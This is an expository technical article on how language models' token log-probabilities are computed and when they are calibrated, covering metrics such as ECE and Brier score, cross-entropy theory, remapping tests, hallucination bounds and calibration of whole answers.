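# Calibration of Token Log-Probabilities and Their Use as a Readout of Model Beliefs

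## Token log-probabilities and what calibration means

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The natural logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. Because the model can do this for any text, an evaluator can write out a question, add a candidate answer, and read off the probability the model assigns to that answer without having the model generate anything. Researchers use this probability to score models on tests, to predict which answers are likely to be wrong and, more ambitiously, to measure how strongly a model believes something. Its usefulness depends heavily on whether it is calibrated, which means, roughly, that things given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time.

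The answer differs between base models and post-trained models. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training covers all later training (supervised fine-tuning on example responses, tuning on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning) and turns the base model into the kind of assistant most people use.

### From text to probabilities

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for how a transformer, the network design behind most language models, turns text into probabilities. The first step converts the text into a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Using single letters as tokens would work but would make sequences very long. Using whole words would make the vocabulary very large and leave no way to represent words outside it. Practical systems therefore use common fragments such as "ing" and "pre", keep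 the single characters so they can represent any text, and add a few special tokens, including one that marks the end of a text.

The network turns each token into a vector and reworks the vectors through many layers. A last matrix multiplication then converts the vector at the current position into a list of scores, one for each vocabulary entry. The scores (or logits) can be any real numbers. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

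pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Many programs also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, one above 1 flattens it, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged.

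For a string of several tokens the chain rule of probability applies. The probability of the whole is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a string is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If a model gives "It's" a probability of 0.25 after some question, and "Paris" 0.8 after the question and "It's", the two-token answer has probability 0.2. In logarithms, −1.386 and −0.223 add up to −1.609. No token can add a positive amount, so a string never has a higher log-probability than its beginning. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) sets out how a model that only predicts the next token defines a probability distribution over whole strings in this way. A whole string includes its end-of-text token. Without that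 token, the probability of "Paris" is the total probability of every continuation that starts with "Paris", including "Paris Hilton".

### Sampled and supplied tokens

A model calculates token probabilities the same way whether it is generating text or scoring a finished text. During generation, the software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Scoring involves no sampling. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the model's input is a sequence of token numbers, and its output is a table whose t-th column holds the distribution for token t+1 given the first t tokens. A mask inside the network keeps each position from using later tokens, so one run over a finished text gives, at every position, the distribution the model would have produced if the text had stopped there. The input doesn't record who wrote each token, so "Paris" after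 a given text has the same conditional log-probability whether the model sampled it or the evaluator typed it.

Speculative decoding, a widely used method for speeding up generation, relies on a model scoring tokens from elsewhere the same way it scores its own. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a procedure in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model scores all of them in a single run. In one example, the large model needed nine runs to produce a sentence of 38 tokens. Let q(x) be the small model's probability of a drafted token x, and p(x) the large model's. The procedure keeps the token if q(x) is no greater than p(x). Otherwise it rejects the token with probability 1 − p(x)/q(x) and draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(0, p − q). Token x therefore enters the text as an accepted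 draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x), so the output has the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

In practice the two numbers can still differ because of the software. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has one setting for the log-probabilities of output tokens and another for those of prompt tokens. By default it reports values from the model's raw output, before temperature and other adjustments, but a user can ask for the adjusted ones. In the toy example, a common rule that keeps only the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 0.9 would discard "Rome" and raise "Paris" from 0.665 to 0.731. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists this kind of reporting difference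 along with a less obvious problem. If software converts generated tokens to text and back, it may split the text differently and so score a different sequence. Passing the token IDs along directly avoids this.

Rounding differences are harder to remove. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two programs running the same weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the same sentence. Most log-probabilities were almost identical, but at one word the two programs ranked different tokens first. In training runs with a smaller model, the average gap was also small, but the log-probabilities of a few extreme tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The gap vanished once both programs used the same code and did their arithmetic in the same fixed order, so it comes from the implementation. It will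 barely change an average over hundreds of questions, but it might change a conclusion that depends on one token.

### What calibration requires

Confidence, in this literature, is the probability a model gives to the answer it ranks first. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

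If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. This definition comes from work on classifiers, such as programs that label images, but it also applies to language models. When the task is to predict text, a prediction is correct if the token the model ranked first is the one that came next. On a multiple-choice question, it is correct if the model ranked the token for the right letter first. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) accordingly takes the probability of that decision token as the model's confidence. Free-form answers are harder to handle because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer.

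This definition concerns only the top answer. A stricter one requires the whole distribution to be calibrated, so that among all cases where the model gives the options a particular set of probabilities, each option is right with its stated frequency. The two definitions are equivalent when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a hypothetical model that assigns the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to options A, B and C in all six possible orders, equally often. Its confidence is always 0.6 and its top answer is right 60 per cent of the time on average, so it passes the usual test. It is also calibrated for each option separately. For example, A is right in 10 per cent of the cases where it gets 0.1. But the model fails the stricter definition, because that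 10 per cent is an average over two different forecasts. A is right 20 per cent of the time when B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.6, and never when those two probabilities are swapped.

This matters for anyone who puts their own answers in the prompt. Such an answer may well rank second or fiftieth in the model's probabilities, and good calibration on top answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on lower-ranked ones.

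### Measuring it

Any finite set of questions has too few cases at exactly 0.8 to measure accuracy there, so evaluators sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. Points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers and found that the 110-layer network was more accurate than the 5-layer one but far more confident than its accuracy warranted. This well-known result does not hold for all large networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Since a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, careful authors print a histogram of confidences beside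 it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For example, a hypothetical model might answer 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and get 85 right, then answer another 100 with confidence 0.6 and get 62 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.02. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.035.

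The choice of bins affects the ECE. With all 200 questions in one bin, mean confidence is 0.75, accuracy is 0.735 and the ECE is 0.015, because the overconfidence at 0.9 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.6. Chance also affects the ECE. The formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated model with 100 questions in each of the two original bins would still have an ECE of about 0.03 on average. The invented model's ECE of 0.035 is therefore no sign of miscalibration.

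The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the invented model scores 0.183. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Unlike the ECE, it needs no bins, and it also rewards a model for giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

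### Calibration is not knowledge

A forecaster who knows that the invented model gets 73.5 per cent of its answers right could give each answer a 0.735 probability of being right without reading the question. This forecaster's ECE would be exactly zero, lower than the model's. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) similarly notes that uniform guesses on a test with equally common classes have an ECE near zero and very low accuracy. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved more generally that, for any feature of the cases, however crude, forecasting the true frequencies given that feature alone produces calibrated forecasts. A feature that identifies each case completely gives the best possible forecaster, while one that is the same for every case gives a forecaster who always states the base rate.

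The reciter lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The reciter scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the invented model scores 0.65. The invented model also has a better Brier score, 0.183 compared with the reciter's 0.195.

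A model can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. If it gave 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones, it would separate them perfectly but be badly overconfident about the wrong ones. An evaluator could use these probabilities to rank answers but could not treat 0.98 as the probability that an answer is correct.

Calibration is also always relative to a set of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition depends crucially on the distribution of cases over which the probability is taken. Suppose that of the invented model's 100 answers at 0.6, half were about geography, with 44 right, and half about chemistry, with 18 right. Accuracy over the mixture is 0.62, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated at 0.6, but accuracy is 0.88 on geography alone and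 0.36 on chemistry alone. Any model would look badly calibrated if it were tested only on questions it gets wrong.

Calibration error varies between real test sets. Before fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, Yaldiz and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.168 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and 0.072 on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of simple science. Accuracy was 0.81 and 0.92, respectively. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.97 on CommonsenseQA and 0.99 on OpenBookQA, so the ECE differed mainly because the CommonsenseQA questions were harder. Since calibration depends on the set of questions, a single probability for a single answer is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. An evaluator who sees a probability of 0.9 for one answer and expects such answers to be right nine times in ten is assuming that the model is well calibrated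 on some class of similar questions.

Any log-probability read off an answer in a prompt therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the model's probabilities match frequencies, both over the questions at hand and for what the evaluator cares about. Training on text pushes base models towards a match, at least for the next token. The second is whether those probabilities express something the model believes about the answer, in any sense of belief that would exclude someone who only recites base rates.

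## Why cross-entropy training produces calibrated probabilities

A base model learns by predicting text that people have written. At each position in a training document, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.303 if it was 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. This procedure does not explicitly measure calibration. The usual explanation of why base models become calibrated anyway takes one line of algebra, but it assumes a perfect model, and no real model is perfect. A newer explanation needs much weaker assumptions, though one of them remains unproved.

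### What the loss rewards

Suppose that after some context the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Lyon" with 0.3 and "Rome" with 0.2, meaning that these would be the frequencies if someone could collect a great many texts with the same beginning. Write pᵢ for these true probabilities and qᵢ for the model's. The expected penalty is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

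The first part is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the next token is, and nothing about the model can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's, written KL(p‖q), and it is the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. It is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero, and equality holds only if q and p are the same. The toy model from the previous section, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, has an expected loss of 1.108 here, made up of 1.030 of entropy and 0.078 of divergence. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

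Training never uses p directly. Most long contexts occur only once in any collection of text, so the data contains only one continuation of each. But the expected penalty for one draw from p is the expression above. Over enough text, the average penalty comes close to its expectation, so lowering the loss lowers the average divergence.

The negative log-probability is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the idea to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971). Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the forecast v and the outcome. If an event has probability 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − v) + 0.3v = 0.7 − 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 1, so training on it would teach a model to assign probability 1 to every event it estimated to be more likely than not. Some post-training objectives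 are not proper either.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the standard short argument that minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the divergence from the data to the model, so the model's probabilities come to reflect the frequencies in the training data.

### Lower loss does not guarantee calibration

No real model reaches the minimum of the loss, because networks have a limited number of weights, training stops after finitely many steps, and much of what would help predict a text is hard to learn. We therefore need to know whether a model that falls short of the minimum is still calibrated.

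It can be, like the forecaster who only recites base rates. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the divergence term in two, so that

loss = entropy of the text + information the forecast misses + calibration error

where the calibration error is the divergence from the actual frequencies, among all contexts with the same forecast, to that forecast. A model that always forecast each token's overall frequency in the language would have a calibration error of zero and miss everything the context could tell it.

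Training lowers the sum of the last two terms, but it might do so by lowering one and raising the other. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this happening in logistic regression, a standard method that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. The data are points on a line, drawn in equal numbers from two classes. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and class 1 from −1 to 3. A point below −1 is therefore certainly in class 0, a point above 1 is certainly in class 1, and a point in between is equally likely to be in either. The correct probability of class 1 steps up from 0 to 1/2 at −1 and from 1/2 to 1 at 1, but logistic regression can adjust only the steepness and position of its curve.

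The curve with the lowest cross-entropy has a steepness of about 1.45. At the point 0.8 it gives class 1 a probability of 0.76, though the true probability is 0.5. Every forecast between 0.5 and 0.81 is too high, and every forecast above 0.81 is too low because those points are all in class 1. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated. But the flat line has a higher loss because it ignores the information in a point's position, so minimising the loss does not select it. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, nonetheless stated that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises this loss.

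### The remapping test

Błasiok and colleagues replace the unreachable minimum with a weaker condition, that no remapping of the model's forecasts lowers its expected loss. A remapping is a rule that changes forecasts based only on their values, not on the question, for example "wherever the model gives 0.7, use 0.6". For any strictly proper loss, a predictor meets this condition exactly when it is perfectly calibrated.

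When a calibrated model forecasts probability v, the event happens with frequency v across those cases. Because the loss is proper, no other forecast does better on them as a group. This holds for every v, so remapping the model's forecasts cannot lower the loss. If the model is miscalibrated, then for some forecasts v the event happens with a different frequency w, and replacing v with w lowers the loss.

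Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that is right only 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Treat each case as a yes-or-no forecast of whether the answer is right. The expected loss is then

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.6956

Remapping 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the average loss to 0.6730 nats. The reduction of about 0.023 nats per case is KL(0.6‖0.7), the divergence from the actual frequency to the forecast. The model is so overconfident on these questions that it would do slightly better by giving 0.5 every time, for a loss of 0.6931.

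Since no real model is perfectly calibrated, the test also needs a version for models that nearly pass. Błasiok and colleagues restrict it to gradual remappings, where the correction changes by no more than the forecast does, since a network could hardly represent a rule full of sudden jumps. The largest saving from any such remapping is the post-processing gap. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible value of

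E[(y − f) · η(f)]

where f is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and η is any gradual function with values between −1 and 1. The function η is a set of weights that can concentrate on a region of forecasts where the errors all lean the same way. For the squared loss they prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 60 per cent of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which equals the lower limit. For cross-entropy, the remapping acts on the model's score before it is converted to a probability, and the definition of the error changes slightly. The limits become twice the square of the error and four times the error. In the example, these limits are 0.02 and 0.4, and the actual gap is 0.023.

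So a small gap guarantees a small calibration error, and vice versa. The square in the lower limit weakens the first guarantee, because the loss becomes less sensitive to calibration error as the error shrinks. Near a frequency of 0.6, a calibration error of 0.01 adds only about 0.0002 nats to the loss, roughly a hundredth of what an error of 0.1 adds.

### Why large models should pass

A model is locally loss-optimal if no simple remapping of its output probabilities lowers the loss. Such a model may still be far from the best possible predictor. Logistic regression fails to be locally loss-optimal because it cannot express the remapping it needs. A deep network can express such a remapping with a few added layers or small changes to its existing weights. If lowering every 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss, gradient descent should have made that change long before training ended.

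This last step is an assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues describe it as informal and probably much older than the papers that state it, and they find it plausible because it is such a weak assumption. In the first of two partial proofs, Błasiok and colleagues consider a procedure that minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity. If a remapping adds at most one unit, the solution already includes any remapping that would reduce the loss by more than λ. The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error at most √λ. Applying this to real networks requires assuming that gradient descent behaves as though it had such a penalty, which some researchers believe but nobody has established.

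The second proof relies on the size of the network instead of a penalty. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network with n nodes is miscalibrated by more than √α on some group of cases that a small network with k nodes could pick out. Attaching a correction adds about k nodes and lowers the loss by more than α. But the lowest achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so k extra nodes can lower it by that much at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. At every other size, the loss-minimising network is calibrated to within √α on all such groups, even if its predictions are far from the truth. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, this allows 10,200 exceptional sizes and an error of up to 0.1. These bounds are loose, although modern networks have far more than 10,200 nodes. Calibration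 on groups is also stricter than the usual definition. It would rule out a model that is calibrated on a mixture of geography and chemistry but badly miscalibrated on each, provided a small network could tell the subjects apart. The theorem concerns the best network of a given size and does not address whether gradient descent finds it or how much data that would take.

The assumption can also be tested directly by looking for a remapping that lowers the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for 45 public models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, mostly on web text from August 2026 that the models were very unlikely to have seen. Their simplest remapping used two adjustable parameters to change the probability of the top-ranked token, and rescaled the others so that the total stayed at 1. They fitted it on half of 96 texts, measured the reduction in loss on the other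 half, and then swapped the halves. The largest reduction was 0.044 per cent, or about 0.001 nats per token, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. This is less than a twentieth of the reduction in the 0.7 example. For one model, the remapping slightly increased the loss. More flexible remappings, which could change the whole distribution, reduced the loss by less than 0.34 per cent, and the largest reductions were in small models.

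They also report an expected calibration error of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on the top-ranked token for the 23 Pythia and Qwen models. This is strong evidence that base models are close to calibrated on ordinary web text, at least for the tokens they rank first. However, failing to find a remapping that lowers the loss does not prove that none exists, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the loss reduction from any particular remapping is only a lower bound on the calibration error.

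### Miscalibration as a slope

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion with less machinery, and then use it to show that calibrated models must make mistakes. They treat the model as a distribution over whole strings. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, let a be the total probability the model gives to A, and let b be the share of training text that falls in A. Now multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The expected loss changes by

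ln(1 − a + s·a) − b · ln s

and the slope of this at s = 1 is a − b. Kalai and colleagues call its size δ and use it as their measure of miscalibration. If the model puts 0.7 of its probability on A and only 0.6 of the text falls there, the slope is 0.1, so a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. The best factor is 0.64, and it saves KL(0.6‖0.7), the same 0.023 nats as before. Wherever δ is not zero the loss is not at a minimum, so any model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should end its training with a small δ. The measure is a weak one, since it compares two totals at a single threshold. A model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

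It is still enough to force errors. Divide the plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid strings. Set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Some valid text will fall below the threshold, because the model hasn't learned it well. If δ is small, the model must place about as much probability below the threshold as the text does. The valid strings there cannot absorb much of it, because each holds at most the threshold amount and valid strings are few compared with errors. Most of that probability therefore goes to errors. Any errors above the threshold add to the total. Kalai and colleagues sum this up in a bound:

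error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid strings / number of errors) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the threshold is wrong on a test that is half real text and half random errors.

Birthdays are the clearest case, since no pattern in the data predicts them. Here the bound depends on the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once, because that share estimates how much of the subject is missing from the training data. If it is 20 per cent, the model should get birthdays wrong at least about 20 per cent of the time. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the figure to about 19 per cent with a billion training examples and a δ of zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, gave an earlier version of the argument that did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

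A model could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to the rest. Its δ would be large, because people writing about someone's birthday usually give a date. Calibration here means agreement with the text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's framework treats a fact as a statement that the distribution of documents contains, with no separate notion of truth.

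Despite this result, log-probabilities can still show a model's uncertainty when its answers are wrong. A calibrated model that has no information about a person's birthday would give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1 in 365. Any date it generated would look like a confident claim and would almost always be wrong, but the probability would be correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, even though they instructed it to answer only if the date was known. DeepSeek-V3 was post-trained, so its probabilities may not have been calibrated, but the different dates show uncertainty that a single answer would not.

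### Repeated passes over the same text

All these arguments concern the loss on new text, but gradient descent lowers the loss on the training text. The two losses are nearly the same when a model sees each document only once, because each document is still new when the model trains on it. They diverge when the model sees the same examples repeatedly.

This explains the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues described in 2017. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in training, one 110-layer network became more accurate but less well calibrated, as its error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its loss on them rose. Networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting, were also worse calibrated.

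Language models have mostly avoided this because text was plentiful, but developers now expect to run short of it. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small models repeatedly on between 10 and 100 million tokens. The loss on new text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes, then rose while the training loss kept falling. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the loss on new text was lowest at pass 16 of 100. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that larger models reach this point sooner and that more text delays it. A few repeats do little harm, and heavier regularisation helps. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay for limited data was 30 times the usual setting.

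A rising loss on new text could come from worse calibration or from poorer information, and these experiments do not separate the two, but there are signs that calibration suffers. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that under repetition the loss rises markedly on high-entropy tokens, where several continuations are plausible and overconfidence would raise the loss most. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training models repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions raised their loss on new solutions and lowered the entropy of their predictions. In a calibrated model the average entropy of the predictions equals the loss, so a loss that rises while entropy falls suggests growing overconfidence. Accuracy on test problems kept improving, much as it had for the image classifier.

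### Unfamiliar text and rare events

The expected loss is an average over the training distribution, so a low loss does not ensure calibration on a particular set of exam questions. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their argument requires local loss optimality on each test set. They consider this plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. Calibration is therefore more likely on a common style of trivia question than on an unusual format that an evaluator has just invented. A correction for one kind of question also may not work for another. In the experiments of *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), the temperature that gave fine-tuned models the best calibration on familiar questions typically failed to improve it on unfamiliar ones.

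A model's own output is also unfamiliar text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue passages from Wikipedia, short stories and computer programs. On human-written continuations, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. When the models wrote the continuations, the entropy of their predictions rose well above that level and kept rising. This is probably because a model occasionally samples a rare token, has had little training on what follows it, and drifts further from normal text with each step. Larger models reduced the mismatch very little on prose. At the rate of improvement Cao, Valiant and Liang consider typical, reducing it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The mismatch shrank faster on programs, which fits this explanation because rare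 tokens make up less of them. The problem has little effect on the probability of a short human-written answer in the prompt, but it does affect an answer at the end of a long generated passage.

Finally, mistakes about rare events have little effect on the loss. Suppose the overconfidence of the 0.7 example affects only one token in a million. Correcting it would lower the average loss by about 0.00000002 nats per token, so training does little to correct it unless the same change also helps elsewhere. Errors in very small probabilities also add little to the loss, even in common contexts. If a token has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model gives it 1 in 1,000, the average loss in that context rises by about 0.0007 nats, a thirtieth of the increase from giving 0.7 instead of 0.6. But the probability is off by a factor of ten, which shifts the log-probability by 2.3, and this error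 affects evaluators who put an unlikely answer in the prompt and read its log-probability.

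## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

The evidence so far concerns single tokens, but an evaluator usually wants the probability of a whole answer, which may be a word, a sentence or a page of working. Calibrated probabilities for each token do not guarantee a calibrated probability for the answer.

In a hypothetical quiz, half the questions have the answer "North Korea" and the other half "South Sudan". A poor model gives "North" and "South" 0.5 each on every question, then gives "Korea" and "Sudan" 0.5 each, regardless of the first word. These token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because every forecast of 0.5 comes true half the time. But multiplying them gives "North Korea" a probability of 0.25, although it is the right answer half the time. Half of the model's probability goes to "North Sudan" and "South Korea", which are never right. Token calibration only requires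 forecasts to be right on average over the contexts that receive them, so it does not require the model to capture how the second word depends on the first.

Real language models do much better than this, but they can split the probability of one answer across several wordings. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Even if it always answers Paris, it could give each of these strings a probability of no more than 0.4.

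### How small errors add up

Divergence obeys a chain rule. If P is the true distribution over texts and Q is the model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ) ]

where the expectation is over beginnings drawn from P. No term is negative, so errors at different tokens never cancel. Consider a model that loses 0.01 nats per token, which is less than half the cost of forecasting 0.7 for something that happens 60 per cent of the time. Over 200 tokens it loses 2 nats. The true distribution then gives a typical text about e², or 7.4, times the probability that the model gives it.

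By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that P and Q give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). For a single token with a divergence of 0.01 nats, this bound is 0.07. For the 200-token text it is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A model could therefore have excellent token forecasts and still be badly wrong about how a long text ends.

That is the worst case, because grouping strings by the answer they give can reduce the divergence but never increase it. If the model errs only in choosing between "Paris" and "It's Paris", its answer probabilities could be perfect. The loss alone doesn't distinguish errors of wording from errors of substance, so a theory of calibrated answers has to deal with answers directly.

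### Answer classes

Nakkiran and colleagues provide such a theory. They start with a function B that takes a question and a string and returns an answer class, so that all the ways of saying Paris fall into one class and all the ways of saying Lyon into another. The probability of a class is the total probability of its strings:

π(k) = Σ p(z | question), over all strings z that B puts in class k

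Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "It's Lyon" with 0.3. The two strings that answer Paris have a total probability of 0.7, although no single string has more than 0.4.

The function B in effect turns the language model into a classifier. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. The model is calibrated on answers if, among questions where the top class has probability 0.7, that class is correct 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Summing over every possible string is infeasible, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers and estimate the confidence as the share that falls in the largest class.

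The theory works for any function B, including one that sorts answers by language or first letter. The same model may be calibrated for one such function and not for another.

### Reweighting whole answers

An ordinary predictor is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its forecasts lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a counterpart for answer classes. A model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no reweighting of a certain kind lowers its expected loss on whole strings. Each reweighting multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. "Paris" and "It's Paris" keep their relative probabilities, so only the balance between answers changes. The factor can depend on the question only through the model's confidence.

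The reason is the same as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about rescaling a set of strings, with the top class as the set. For questions on which that class has probability v and is correct with frequency a, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is v − a, so some factor other than 1 lowers the loss exactly when v and a differ. With v = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor is again 0.64 and the saving is 0.023 nats per answer. For an answer of 20 tokens, that is about 0.001 nats per token, which is a weak training signal.

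A language model cannot reweight whole strings directly, because it only outputs probabilities for the next token. It has to spread the correction over the answer, starting with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the rule for doing so:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 + (s − 1)·g)

Here g is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if this token comes next. In the example, the model starts with "Paris" (probability 0.4, g = 1) or "It's" (probability 0.6, g = 0.5). With s = 0.643, the rule multiplies 0.4 by 0.643 and 0.6 by 0.821. Rescaling then gives 0.343 and 0.657. After "It's", the same rule lowers "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.391. The probability of the Paris class now totals 0.343 + 0.657 × 0.391 = 0.600, as intended.

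To apply the rule, the model has to compute its confidence in the top class before it writes anything, since that determines s, and it needs g at every token. Both numbers are predictions of what the model itself will answer, so it does not need to know the capital of France to compute them. Predicting its own answer should be easy for a question about a capital city. But on a word problem that takes several steps of arithmetic, a model that writes out its working usually cannot predict the final number until most of the working is done, so it cannot make the correction even where doing so would lower its loss.

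### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on answers if and only if no reweighting lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if no reweighting lowers its loss by much.

Applying this equivalence to real models requires two further claims, and neither is fully proven. The first is that training leaves no easily learned reweighting that would lower the loss. This is the same assumption made for ordinary predictors, with the same partial support. The second is that a model can easily learn these reweightings if it can predict its own answers. The proof shows that a small circuit could compute the corrected token probabilities from the model's original probabilities, its confidence and g, but not that gradient descent would find that circuit.

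Together these steps give a testable conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on answers if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, and if the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues do not think TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, meets the second condition, so they would not be surprised by miscalibration on it.

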